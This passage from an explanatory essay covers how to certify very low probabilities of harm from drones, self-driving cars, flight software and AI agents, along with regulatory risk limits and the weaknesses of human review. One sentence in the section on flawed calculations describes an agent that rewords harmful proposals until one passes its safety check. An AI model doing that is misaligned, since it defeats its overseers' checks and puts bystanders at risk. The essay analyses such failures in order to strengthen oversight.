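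Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set a much stricter target of one death in a billion hours. They assume society will want autonomous cars to be 1,000 times safer than human drivers, and estimate that showing this would take about thirty billion miles. That distance is too short for 95 percent confidence, which takes three times as many miles, because a car exactly at the limit would have about a 37 percent chance of driving a billion hours without a death. They add that changing a single line of the planning software would mean starting again, because the change might introduce a new kind of failure.

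*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads by 2020. For any harm that never occurred over that distance, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one occurrence per 7 million miles. That limit is informative about minor collisions but not about deaths, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had an 80 percent chance of covering 20 million miles without killing anyone.

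Larger fleets collect evidence faster. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* asks why the RAND calculation assumes only 100 cars. That fleet would take about 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles, one of RAND's larger targets. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover that distance in 14 years, and 275 million miles in about five months. But those cars would already be in ordinary use. If they were as dangerous as human drivers, they would kill three people on average over the 275 million miles, and some of the dead could be bystanders.

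Companies can limit how many people are exposed to this risk at once by releasing vehicles in stages, but this doesn't reduce the total distance that the rule requires. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a small early deployment supports a claim about the next short period of operation, and safe operation during that period justifies a larger deployment.

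### The 1993 arguments

Aviation engineers faced the same difficulty long before self-driving cars. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a flight system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, or about once every 10 billion hours. One copy on a test bench would take over a million years, on average, to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

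They then examine two possible shortcuts. The first is to remove bugs one at a time and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input as programmers removed its first few bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years because the program would hardly ever fail by then.

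The second shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and let their versions vote. The vote can go wrong only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million inputs, independently of the others, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion inputs. At one input per second, the system would fail about once in 90 million hours. If the failures aren't independent, the probability of a system failure could be as high as 1 percent per hour.

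Testing for independence raises the original problem again. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. Suppose two actually fail together once in 10 million hours. After 100 years of testing, the engineers would most likely have seen no joint failure and might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Where joint failures are common enough to observe, they have been evidence against independence. In the best-known experiment, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

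Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about failure-free testing. A clean record is weak evidence about a much longer future. If someone starts by considering every failure probability equally likely, n trials without failure leave only about an even chance that the next n will also pass. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical systems, while another part warns that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

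Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely but take little time to test. If a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, showing that it meets their target would take 16 months instead of a million years. Many gates for software agents are closer to this case than to flight control, since engineers can run copies of the agent in parallel. Running 3 million test calls may then be feasible, but it is harder to make them resemble the calls the agent will make in an office, where people can plant new instructions in its email.

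### Starting from a partial belief

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have verified a simple emergency brake, or seen how similar designs performed. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use this knowledge without inventing a detailed prior they could not defend.

In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed for autonomous vehicles, the assessor states a confidence θ that the true failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε. The assessor also sets a floor, since even perfect software cannot prevent a burst tyre. Many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test. For a test without failures, the worst prior puts a weight of θ exactly at the goal and the rest only just above the claimed limit p, where failures are hardest to tell apart from an acceptable rate. To reach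 a confidence of c, the number of failure-free miles must be

n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

Suppose an assessor wants to claim with 95 percent confidence that an autonomous vehicle kills no more often than human drivers do, and the vehicle's engineering goal is a death rate 100 times lower than theirs. If the assessor is already 90 percent sure that the vehicle meets this goal, the claim requires 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. If the assessor is only 10 percent sure, it requires 476 million.

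These savings come entirely from the prior belief. If θ is 95 percent, the formula gives zero miles, because the assessor was already as confident as the claim requires. The reasons for the prior therefore need as much scrutiny as the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to have no safety faults. That is a sensible question for an emergency brake with conventional software, but there may be few systems similar to a new kind of neural network.

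The method also requires more driving than RAND's approach once failures occur. With 43 deaths, supporting a claim 20 percent better than the human rate would take 79 billion miles instead of about 5 billion. Without other evidence, no amount of driving can support a claim below the engineering goal, because the prior provides no grounds for believing the rate is lower than that.

A new city or a new software version can undo much of the saving. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. Zhao and colleagues would carry over some of the old evidence if the assessor has a stated confidence that the new version is no worse. After 69 million miles with the old version, an assessor with 99 percent confidence needs about 19 million miles with the new one. An assessor with 80 percent confidence needs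 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because the assessor no longer has a direct belief that the vehicle meets the goal.

A car's log might show that its safety monitor made four errors in 50,000 decisions, but not which were missed hazards and which were false alarms. Salako and Muhammad found that even conservative use of such coarse records can produce dangerously optimistic claims. Their calculations assume that engineers have labelled the errors correctly, which can be difficult. If the monitor made the car brake and nothing happened, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary.

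### Making rare events frequent

In ordinary driving or flying, almost every trial is uneventful and provides little information about accidents. He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, call this the "curse of rarity". A simulator can get around it by producing dangerous situations far more often than they really occur and then giving each one less weight. This is called importance sampling. If s is a situation, P(s) its real probability and Q(s) its probability in the simulator, then

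P(harm) = average over simulated runs of [harm × P(s) / Q(s)]

where harm is 1 if the run ends in harm and 0 otherwise. Q must give every harmful situation some chance of appearing.

Suppose that a sudden gust strikes the delivery drone on one landing in 10,000, and that one gust in 100 causes an injury. The risk is then one in a million, and plain simulation would need about 100 million landings to produce 100 injuries. An engineer can instead put a gust in half of the simulated landings. Each run with a gust then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 runs there will be about 10,000 gusts and 100 injuries, so the estimate is

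100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 0.000001

This gives the same answer with one five-thousandth of the runs, but it relies on the engineer's figure for how often gusts occur. If gusts actually strike one landing in 1,000, the true risk is ten times higher than the estimate, and more runs won't reveal the error. The simulator must also correctly model how a gust affects the drone. If it doesn't include dogs, the estimate omits the risk that one startles someone into the drone's path.

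Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the car. Even if a simulator perfectly predicts one driving program's accident rate, a new program might occasionally make an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers in ways the simulator doesn't reproduce. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, but how well those miles support a claim about real roads depends on how closely the simulated drivers behave like real ones. Simulation gives stronger evidence about gusts of wind, which engineers can measure with instruments and reproduce in a wind tunnel, than about drivers' reactions to something new.

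### Splitting the claim

The yard calculation in the first section divides a rare event into more common ones. An injury requires an occupied yard (probability 0.02), a drone that fails to detect the person (0.05) and a landing that hurts them (0.1). Multiplied together, these give one injury in 10,000 attempted deliveries. Engineers can estimate the first two rates from a few hundred trials each and test the third with dummies, without landing 30,000 drones near real people.

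Multiplying the rates assumes that each rate still applies after the earlier events have happened. But small children, for example, may be both harder to detect and easier to injure. If a landing hurts half the people the detector misses, instead of a tenth, the risk is five times higher, even if the overall miss rate is correct. Testers can reduce this problem by measuring the injury rate among the kinds of people the detector misses.

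Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues divide their claim for cars in a similar way. A set of formal driving rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is meant to guarantee that the car's planning never causes an accident, so the remaining risk comes from sensing errors. At least two independent subsystems must be able to detect any object. If each misses a dangerous object in one hour out of 32,000, and the misses are independent, both will miss one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the rule for failure-free tests, confirming the rate for one subsystem takes about 96,000 hours, close to the 100,000 hours of data they consider enough. Confirming the joint rate directly would take 3 billion hours. Butler and Finelli's objection applies fully here, because heavy rain could blind a camera and a laser scanner at the same moment.

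Bev Littlewood and John Rushby proposed a different division, which *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes as simple enough for any engineer to calculate. It pairs a complicated channel A with a backup B that is simple enough to be completely free of faults. Both can fail together only if A fails and B contains a fault, so

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B contains a fault)

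If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and engineers are 99 percent sure that B has no faults, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most one in 100,000. Multiplying is legitimate for a given pair of programs because whether B contains a fault is a fixed fact about B and, unlike a failure, doesn't vary with the input. But the engineers' doubts about A and B may be connected. If both teams worked from a specification that omitted children, A will fail more often than expected and B will contain a fault. The 99 percent also has to come from a proof or a track record, so this argument depends on a prior belief too.

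### When the calculation itself is wrong

All these methods give a probability that holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this condition can matter more than the number. They wrote about global catastrophes, but the arithmetic applies equally to a certificate:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

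If a certificate states one in a billion, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and harm has probability 1 in 1,000 when it is flawed, then

P(harm) ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The true probability of harm is about one in a million, a thousand times the one in a billion that the certificate states. The same chance of a flaw would double the risk if the certificate stated one in a million, but would raise it by only 1 percent if the certificate stated one in 10,000.

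A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if they all checked as carefully as the leading ones. They also describe a safety argument for a particle collider in the United States that put the risk of a planetary disaster below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw somewhere. Two researchers found a gap in the argument after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, but nobody had known that before they made the correction.

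A flaw could also mean the risk is lower than stated, but a figure of one in a billion can rise by far more than it can fall. A second, independent argument reduces the chance of error, which is how Ord and colleagues answer the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything because nobody can remove all possibility of error. If the second argument also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the same probability of harm when both fail, the total risk is about two in a billion. The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider did something similar for black holes, giving three arguments, each covering the case where the earlier ones fail. As with the three versions of a program, the benefit depends on the arguments having different weaknesses.

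The probability of harm when the certificate is flawed matters as much as the chance of a flaw. For the drone, a worthless certificate might be no worse than landing without looking, which injures someone with probability 0.002. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a worthless certificate would then add 0.000002 to the risk, or 2 percent of the drone's threshold. But an agent that rewords harmful proposals until one passes is searching for flaws, and harm is nearly certain once it finds one. For that agent, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a findable flaw means a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

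Ord and colleagues divide flaws into errors of theory, of modelling and of calculation. A small proof checker makes calculation errors very unlikely but does not address the other two kinds. In the proof for the drone in gusty wind, the bound on the risk is one in a million if the drone starts 35 metres from the person, and one in a billion if it starts at 52 metres. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the wind is as bad as in the less favourable case considered there. From 52 metres, that wind gives a risk of about 0.00003, so the overall risk is about 0.0000003, or 300 times the proven bound. The extra 17 metres make the flight safer, but by far less than the thousandfold drop in the bound. Better measurements of the wind would reduce the remaining risk more than a longer proof would.

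The cautious Bayesian bound accounts only for uncertainty among the theories on its list. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the true theory is missing, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm in that case, the risk is about 1 in a million, even if the bound is 1 in a billion.

Calibrated thresholds seldom run into this problem at one in a billion, because they could not state such a figure without almost a billion recorded cases. They run into it at much higher probabilities. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the next case no longer resembles the records, and harm then has a probability of 5 percent, the extra risk is 0.0005. That is five times the drone's threshold of 0.0001, and collecting more records of the old kind would not lower it.

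## Which threshold, and over how many actions

A drone that lands 10,000 times a year and only just meets a threshold of 0.0001 per landing will injure one person a year on average. A fleet of 100 such drones will injure about 100 people a year, even though every landing has a valid certificate. So even when the evidence supports a certificate, somebody has to decide what the threshold should be, whom it protects and how many actions it covers.

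### How small risks add up

If each of n actions causes harm with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(at least one harm) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each action has an independent 0.1 probability of causing harm, the probability of causing harm at least once in 25 actions is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. An agent can therefore stay within a limit of 0.1 on every action and still be likely to cause harm before it finishes.

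For a large fleet, starting from the total allowed harm makes more sense. Suppose a company's software agents take a million actions a day and are allowed one expected harm a year. The average allowance is then 1/365,000,000, or about 2.7 in a billion, per action. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the agents meet it would take about 1.1 billion actions without harm, or about three years of the fleet's work.

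The actions don't have to share the allowance equally. If 999,000 of the daily actions only read web pages and cannot hurt anyone, the other 1,000 may each carry a risk of 2.7 in a million, and about 1.1 million harmless trials would be enough. But the company must then show that reading web pages is harmless, because a risk of even one in a billion per page would use up more than a third of the year's allowance.

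### Risk budgets

A risk budget enforces a total by subtracting each action's bound before the action runs. When the next bound is larger than what remains, the system must abstain. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the bounds and B is the budget, then

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≤ B implies P(harm in the episode) ≤ B

This holds even if later actions depend on earlier ones, provided that each bound takes account of everything that has happened so far.

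With a risk budget of 0.01 for 25 actions, an equal split allows 0.0004 each. If 24 of the actions need only 0.0001 each, 0.0076 is left for one difficult action that the equal split would have blocked. But an agent that uses up its budget early may run out halfway through a task. A drone that runs out still has to fly home, so the operator should reserve part of the budget for that fallback.

The chances that the bounds are wrong add up too. If each of 25 bounds has a 5 percent chance of being too low, independently of the others, at least one will be too low in about 72 percent of episodes. The cautious Bayesian bound avoids this problem because a single confidence level covers every step of the run.

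Calibrating on whole episodes, as G-CARB does, also limits the total for an episode, but neither method limits the number of episodes. An operator could divide one job into ten and get ten budgets, or several companies could each use a full budget in the same city. Only someone with authority over all the operators can limit the total across episodes.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US rocket launches, has suggested an annual risk budget for all launches, according to the FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Launch and Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2026). The budget would be based on the industry's value to the nation compared with other kinds of transport. Each mission's limit would depend on what the rocket could do, such as how much mass it could carry to orbit. Some members were interested, but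 the committee, which represents industry and government, did not agree on any approach.

### Limits already in force

Regulators already set numerical limits on harm to people outside the task, though they count them in different ways.

| Activity | What the limit covers | Limit | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rocket launch | Expected casualties among the public as a whole | 0.0001 | One launch |
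| US rocket launch | Probability of a casualty for any one member of the public | 1 in a million | One launch |
| US airliner | Each kind of catastrophic failure | About 1 in a billion | One flight hour |
| EU drone | Deaths on the ground | 1 in a million | One flight hour |
| EU drone | Mid-air collisions, mainly in uncontrolled airspace | 1 in 10 million | One flight hour |
| EU drone | Mid-air collisions, mainly in controlled airspace | 1 in a billion | One flight hour |

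The launch rules come closest to requiring a certificate before an action. *Safety Requirements*, in the eCFR (the online text of the US regulations), allows an operator to start a flight only if all the risks to the public meet the limits. For an orbital launch, the limits cover everything from liftoff until the vehicle reaches orbit, so they cap the total risk of one episode. The supporting analysis must be statistically valid and at least as cautious as past accidents and tests suggest. The limits for people working at neighbouring launch sites allow twice the expected casualties and ten times the individual risk.

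The airliner figure comes from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance and not legally binding. The regulation requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", and the guidance gives a numerical limit for that phrase. According to the guidance, a numerical analysis is generally not enough by itself, and a single failure must never cause a catastrophe.

The limit of one in a billion comes from dividing a larger limit among many kinds of failure. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that all of an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a typical large aircraft has 100 kinds of failure that could cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once in a billion hours.

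The European drone limits are targets in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). They apply to flights that carry more risk than the simplest category but do not need full aircraft certification. Operators follow a ten-step assessment that assigns safety requirements meant to achieve the targets. The delivery drone's threshold of 0.0001 injuries per landing looks lax by comparison. At four landings per flight hour, with one injury in 100 fatal, it would allow four deaths per million flight hours, four times the European target.

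### One person and the whole public

The launch rules need both an individual and a collective limit because a launch can meet either one while exceeding the other. Suppose one person is fishing alone near the flight path, with a 0.00005 chance of becoming a casualty. The expected number of casualties is half the collective limit, but the risk to that person is 50 times the individual limit. Now suppose 1,000 people in a town each face a risk of 0.0000005. Each person's risk is half the individual limit, but the expected number of casualties is 0.0005, five times the collective limit.

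Both limits apply to one launch at a time, so neither caps the risk over a year. If a site launches 100 rockets a year and the same resident faces the maximum risk each time, that resident's annual risk is about 1 in 10,000. The Netherlands sets an annual limit instead. *Third Party Risk Indicators and Their Use in Safety Regulations* (Jiang, Blom and Sharpanskykh, 2020) reports that an unprotected person living permanently in a populated area near a Dutch airport, transport route or hazardous installation may face at most a 1 in a million chance per year of being killed by an accident there.

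Jiang and colleagues found that the drone rules of the time did not account for the risk that builds up when many flights pass over the same people. Suppose each flight over a house has a 1 in 10 billion chance of killing a given resident. With 100 flights a day, the resident's annual risk is about 3.7 in a million, nearly four times the Dutch limit. The 2025 European target is still a rate per flight hour, so it also leaves out this accumulated risk.

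Averaging along a route can hide a similar concentration of risk. The consultancy Egis notes that drone operators used to average the population density below the flight path. Averaging suits passengers, who are exposed for the whole flight, but ten minutes over fields doesn't make the drone any safer for someone in the crowded market it flies over next.

A limit can concentrate risk in one area. The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee complains that strict limits for flights over land push almost all launches over the ocean, often over the same waters, which increases the risk there.

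### How severity should change the limit

The more harm a failure could do, the rarer it should be. The FAA's guidance for airliners allows a failure that might cause physical distress or minor injuries about once in 100,000 flight hours, one that could kill or seriously injure a few people about once in 10 million hours, and one that could kill many about once in a billion. Limits for software agents could similarly be far stricter for shutting down a hospital's server than for leaking one email address.

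Like a military casualty cut-off value, a limit on expected casualties does not distinguish one large accident from many small ones. Some countries weight large accidents more heavily. With N for the number of people killed in a year's accidents, they set a limit of the form

P(N ≥ n) < C / n^a

where C fixes the overall strictness and a sets the aversion to large accidents. Jiang and colleagues give the United Kingdom as an example of a equal to 1, which they call risk-neutral, and the Netherlands as an example of a equal to 2. If C is 0.001, an accident that kills at least 100 people must have an annual probability below 1 in 100,000 under the first rule and below 1 in 10 million under the second.

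This choice matters for a fleet that runs the same software everywhere. A fault with a 1 percent chance per year of harming 100 people on the same day would fit within a budget of one expected harm a year but would far exceed either limit.

The launch rules handle rare disasters differently. Unless an operator can safely abort the flight or has demonstrated enough reliability, any foreseeable failure must cause at most 0.001 expected casualties *if it happens*, however unlikely it is. The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee objects that a spacecraft returning over populated land will exceed this limit even if it almost never fails. Aborting would not help, because blowing up the craft would only scatter the debris. The benchmark for demonstrated reliability is 87,000 flights without a failure, and the FAA had licensed only 54 re-entries when the committee reported, so operators have to ask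 for waivers. The rule's advantage is that it does not rely on the probability of failure, which is the hardest number to support with evidence.

### No worse than a human operator

A common way to justify a limit is to compare the system with the people it would replace. EASA uses a version of this argument for its drone targets. It aims to expose people outside the operation to no more risk than manned aviation does, a level it regards as socially acceptable.

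Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, accepts comparison with human drivers as a starting point but says it is difficult to do fairly. A new robotaxi on good roads in mild weather should not be compared with all human drivers, who include drunk people and people in 20-year-old cars. The choice of driver matters too. If every car drove like a licensed 18-year-old, each would meet the standard for an individual driver, but the roads would be more dangerous because most drivers today are older and safer.

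His main objection is that a good average can hide a concentration of harm. He imagines that autonomous cars reduce US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child in a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. In a less extreme example, passengers face no risk at all while the risk to pedestrians triples, which would raise pedestrian deaths from the 7,522 recorded in 2022 to about 22,600. Total deaths would still fall by more than 40 percent, but people who could not afford a robotaxi would be in much greater danger.

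Koopman would therefore replace the single number with several limits that a vehicle must meet separately, so that a good result on one could not make up for failing another. The vehicle should be no worse than comparable human-driven vehicles on average, should not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group, and should avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver would.

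These additional limits protect bystanders whom a limit on average risk alone could leave in danger, but they can also lead to more deaths overall. Keeping Koopman's imaginary cars off the road to protect the children would mean 30,000 more deaths a year than allowing them, at least until engineers fixed the fault. Limits for separate groups also require more evidence. If a group accounts for 1 percent of the people a car encounters, showing that its rate of harm is acceptably low takes roughly 100 times as much driving as showing the same rate for everyone.

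### As low as reasonably practicable

Under British safety law, the test is often whether an operator could reasonably reduce the risk further. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues) describes three bands of risk: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. In the middle band, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the burden of further measures would far outweigh their benefit.

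If the delivery drone calculates a risk of 0.00009 after one clear reading, a fixed threshold of 0.0001 allows it to land. The British principle would probably require a second reading first, because that takes only a few seconds and may greatly reduce the risk.

This principle tends to make requirements stricter as technology improves. The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for rockets, asking the FAA to consider raising the limits on launch risk because analysis has improved and the industry has become more important. It notes that the limits are more than 15 years old and now have to cover additional risks to ships, and that strict limits reduce operators' launch opportunities. In July 2026, *FAA Forming Committee to Weigh on Part 450 Licensing Rule Update* (Smith, 2026) reported that the agency would set up a committee to recommend changes to the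 launch rules.

### Harm compared with abstention

A third approach compares the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining, as the guardrail in Scientist AI does. Similarly, the eCFR requires rocket operators to design abort rules that do not end a flight when ending it would put the public at more collective risk than letting it continue. For example, destroying a failing rocket over a town could be more dangerous than letting it continue if it will soon reach the sea.

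The comparison depends on what happens if the system does not act. If the drone does not land, a van may deliver the parcel and could hit a cyclist on the way. Counting the van's risk could make a fairly dangerous landing look acceptable unless the landing's risk also has an absolute limit.

### A limit chosen by the people exposed

The three approaches described so far leave the decision to engineers and regulators. Bystanders have not consented to the risk, and the nearest substitute for consent is to have their representatives help set the limit.

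For autonomous weapons, Blanchard and colleagues propose that analysts rate how likely and how severe each harm is, and treat a low probability as a higher risk if the knowledge behind it is weak. A forum including armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations would then weigh the risk to legal and ethical principles against the military benefit. Blanchard and colleagues give a formula for this comparison but decline to put numbers into it, because there is no consensus on the risks and any values could seem arbitrary.

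Their illustrative rating scale is too coarse for a certificate of low harm. Its lowest band covers every probability up to 20 percent, and the scale rates even a serious harm in that band as negligible. They acknowledge that deciding who belongs in the forum is harder still. The civilians most likely to be near a future strike may live in a country with little influence over the discussion. Opponents who think lethal force should never be authorised on the basis of a number would reject the result even if the forum were fair.

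### Confidence and refused actions

The 30,000 harmless landings support a limit of 0.0001 with 95 percent confidence. The limit rises to 0.00015 with 99 percent confidence and 0.00023 with 99.9 percent. If a regulator requires 99.9 percent confidence in the 0.0001 limit, the operator needs about 69,000 harmless landings, which would support a limit of 0.000043 with 95 percent confidence. Until the operator has the extra evidence, the drone must refuse landings it would otherwise have made, even though those landings are no more dangerous.

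The number of deliveries a stricter threshold gives up for each injury it prevents also depends on which actions it blocks. Suppose the drone gets 20,000 clear readings in each of the four quiet yards and one busy yard from the first section. A threshold of 0.0001 allows the 80,000 landings in quiet yards, which injure about two people. Raising it to 0.0005 also allows the 20,000 landings in the busy yard, which injure nearly ten more. A threshold of 0.00002 blocks all 100,000 landings, so nobody is injured.

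Measurements can establish most of these figures, such as how often people are in each yard and how many injuries a second look would prevent. They can also show whether harm falls mainly on one group, or whether a limit per landing allows too much harm over a year. This would settle some disagreements about thresholds, because people who disagree about the limit may be assuming different numbers of flights.

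Measuring injury rates is not enough to decide whether about 2,000 extra deliveries to the busy yard are worth one injury. The drone injures someone about once in 2,000 landings, so if vans injured someone once in every 1,000 deliveries there, landing the drone would cause fewer injuries overall than sending a van. But it would also move the risk from people on the road to people in the yard, and someone would still have to decide whether that is fair.

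## What human review of certificates adds

Besides setting the threshold, people can check the certificates. Whether this makes bystanders safer depends mainly on how many wrong certificates they catch that the verifier missed.

### Forms of review

| Form | When a person looks | What gets past |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Before each action | Whatever a tired or hurried reviewer overlooks |
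| Review of flagged actions | Before the actions that a rule or program picks out | Wrong certificates that nobody flags |
| Audit of samples | After the actions | Every harm that has already happened |
| Senior review | Before anyone uses the system | Facts that arise only when the system acts |

A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 uses the second form. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the instruction requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to software functions critical for safety or security.

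A record marked "approved" may not mean that anyone could have stopped the action, so Wang has each action certificate specify the kind of approval. Sometimes the governance program can hold the action until a person decides, or another program close to the action enforces the decision. In other cases, the action runs without a firm check beforehand, or the governance program is notified only afterwards.

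### Ten wrong certificates in 10,000

Suppose a fleet produces 10,000 certificates a day and 10 are wrong, meaning that the true risk is above the threshold. A reviewer who checks them all catches 60 percent of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 2 percent of the sound ones. (These figures are illustrative.)

- Wrong certificates stopped: 0.6 × 10 = 6
- Wrong certificates let through: 10 − 6 = 4
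- Safe actions blocked: 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200
- Work, at two minutes each: 10,000 × 2 / 60 ≈ 333 hours

The review takes about 42 people a full day. They spend 56 hours and block 33 safe actions for each wrong certificate they stop. This may be worthwhile when the certificates are for landings near people, but not when the worst outcome is a misdirected email.

If the reviewers instead see only the system's own summary, such as "landing zone clear, risk 0.00008", and catch 10 percent of the wrong certificates, they stop one and let nine through. If they still take two minutes per certificate and reject 2 percent of the sound ones, the review takes as much time and wrongly rejects as many certificates as before. The summary is a poor basis for review because it repeats the system's mistakes. If a shed blocked the camera's view, the summary will not mention anyone standing behind it.

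Having a program flag certificates for review can make better use of the same reviewers. Suppose it flags 500 certificates, including eight of the wrong ones. If reviewers spend ten minutes on each flagged certificate and catch 90 percent of the wrong ones among them, they will find about seven of the eight.

| Arrangement | Wrong ones stopped | Wrong ones let through | Safe actions blocked | Hours a day |
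|---|---|---|---|---|
| All certificates, with the evidence | 6 | 4 | 200 | 333 |
| All certificates, summary only | 1 | 9 | 200 | 333 |
| 500 flagged certificates, with the evidence | About 7 | About 3 | 10 | 83 |

The benefit of human review depends on how many wrong certificates the program flags. If it flagged only four of them, the reviewers could stop at most four, however carefully they worked.

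The 60 percent is also hard to sustain, because people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, 2005), people who searched cluttered images for tools missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. In the fleet, only one certificate in 1,000 is wrong, so each of the 42 reviewers would see about 240 certificates a day and come across a wrong one about once every four days.

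### Automation bias

Reviewers may also rely too much on a machine's advice, which psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. All the students in the study had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that usually announced events and recommended responses. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students with only the gauges. When the gauges showed that the aid's recommendation was wrong, students still followed it about 65 percent of the time.

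Experienced reviewers catch more of an automated system's errors than inexperienced ones do, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main test, 12 of the 40 suggested ratings were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82 percent and 46 percent correctly.

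In both experiments, people could see the raw evidence and still followed bad advice. The settings differ from certificate review, though. Nearly a third of the suggestions the radiologists received were wrong, so they had far more chances to become suspicious than the fleet's reviewers would.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

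The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains the first case. The Patriot system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, partly because its criteria for such missiles were too broad. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and mainly to recognise threats rather than false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

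A US Defense Science Board task force (2005) noted that Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Those numbers were a reason to doubt an alarm, but the crew at the console had little time to question one and little independent information to go on.

### Twenty seconds for a target in Gaza

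Yuval Abraham's 2024 article in *+972 Magazine*, cited earlier for the Gaza casualty limits, also describes how officers approved targets. According to his unnamed Israeli intelligence sources, a system called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that the person was male, although the army knew that about 10 percent of the system's identifications were wrong. One source said he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

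The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own directives. Outsiders lack the records needed to test either account.

If the sources are right, the check could hardly have caught the errors that mattered. It would reveal that the system had marked a woman by mistake, but it would miss a civilian man with the same name as a militant. Twenty seconds may be enough for a useful check if the reviewer asks the right question, but asking whether the target was a man would not have caught most of the wrongly marked people.

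### How people approve software agents' requests

The most detailed recent figures on human approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93 percent of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97 percent by August 2026.

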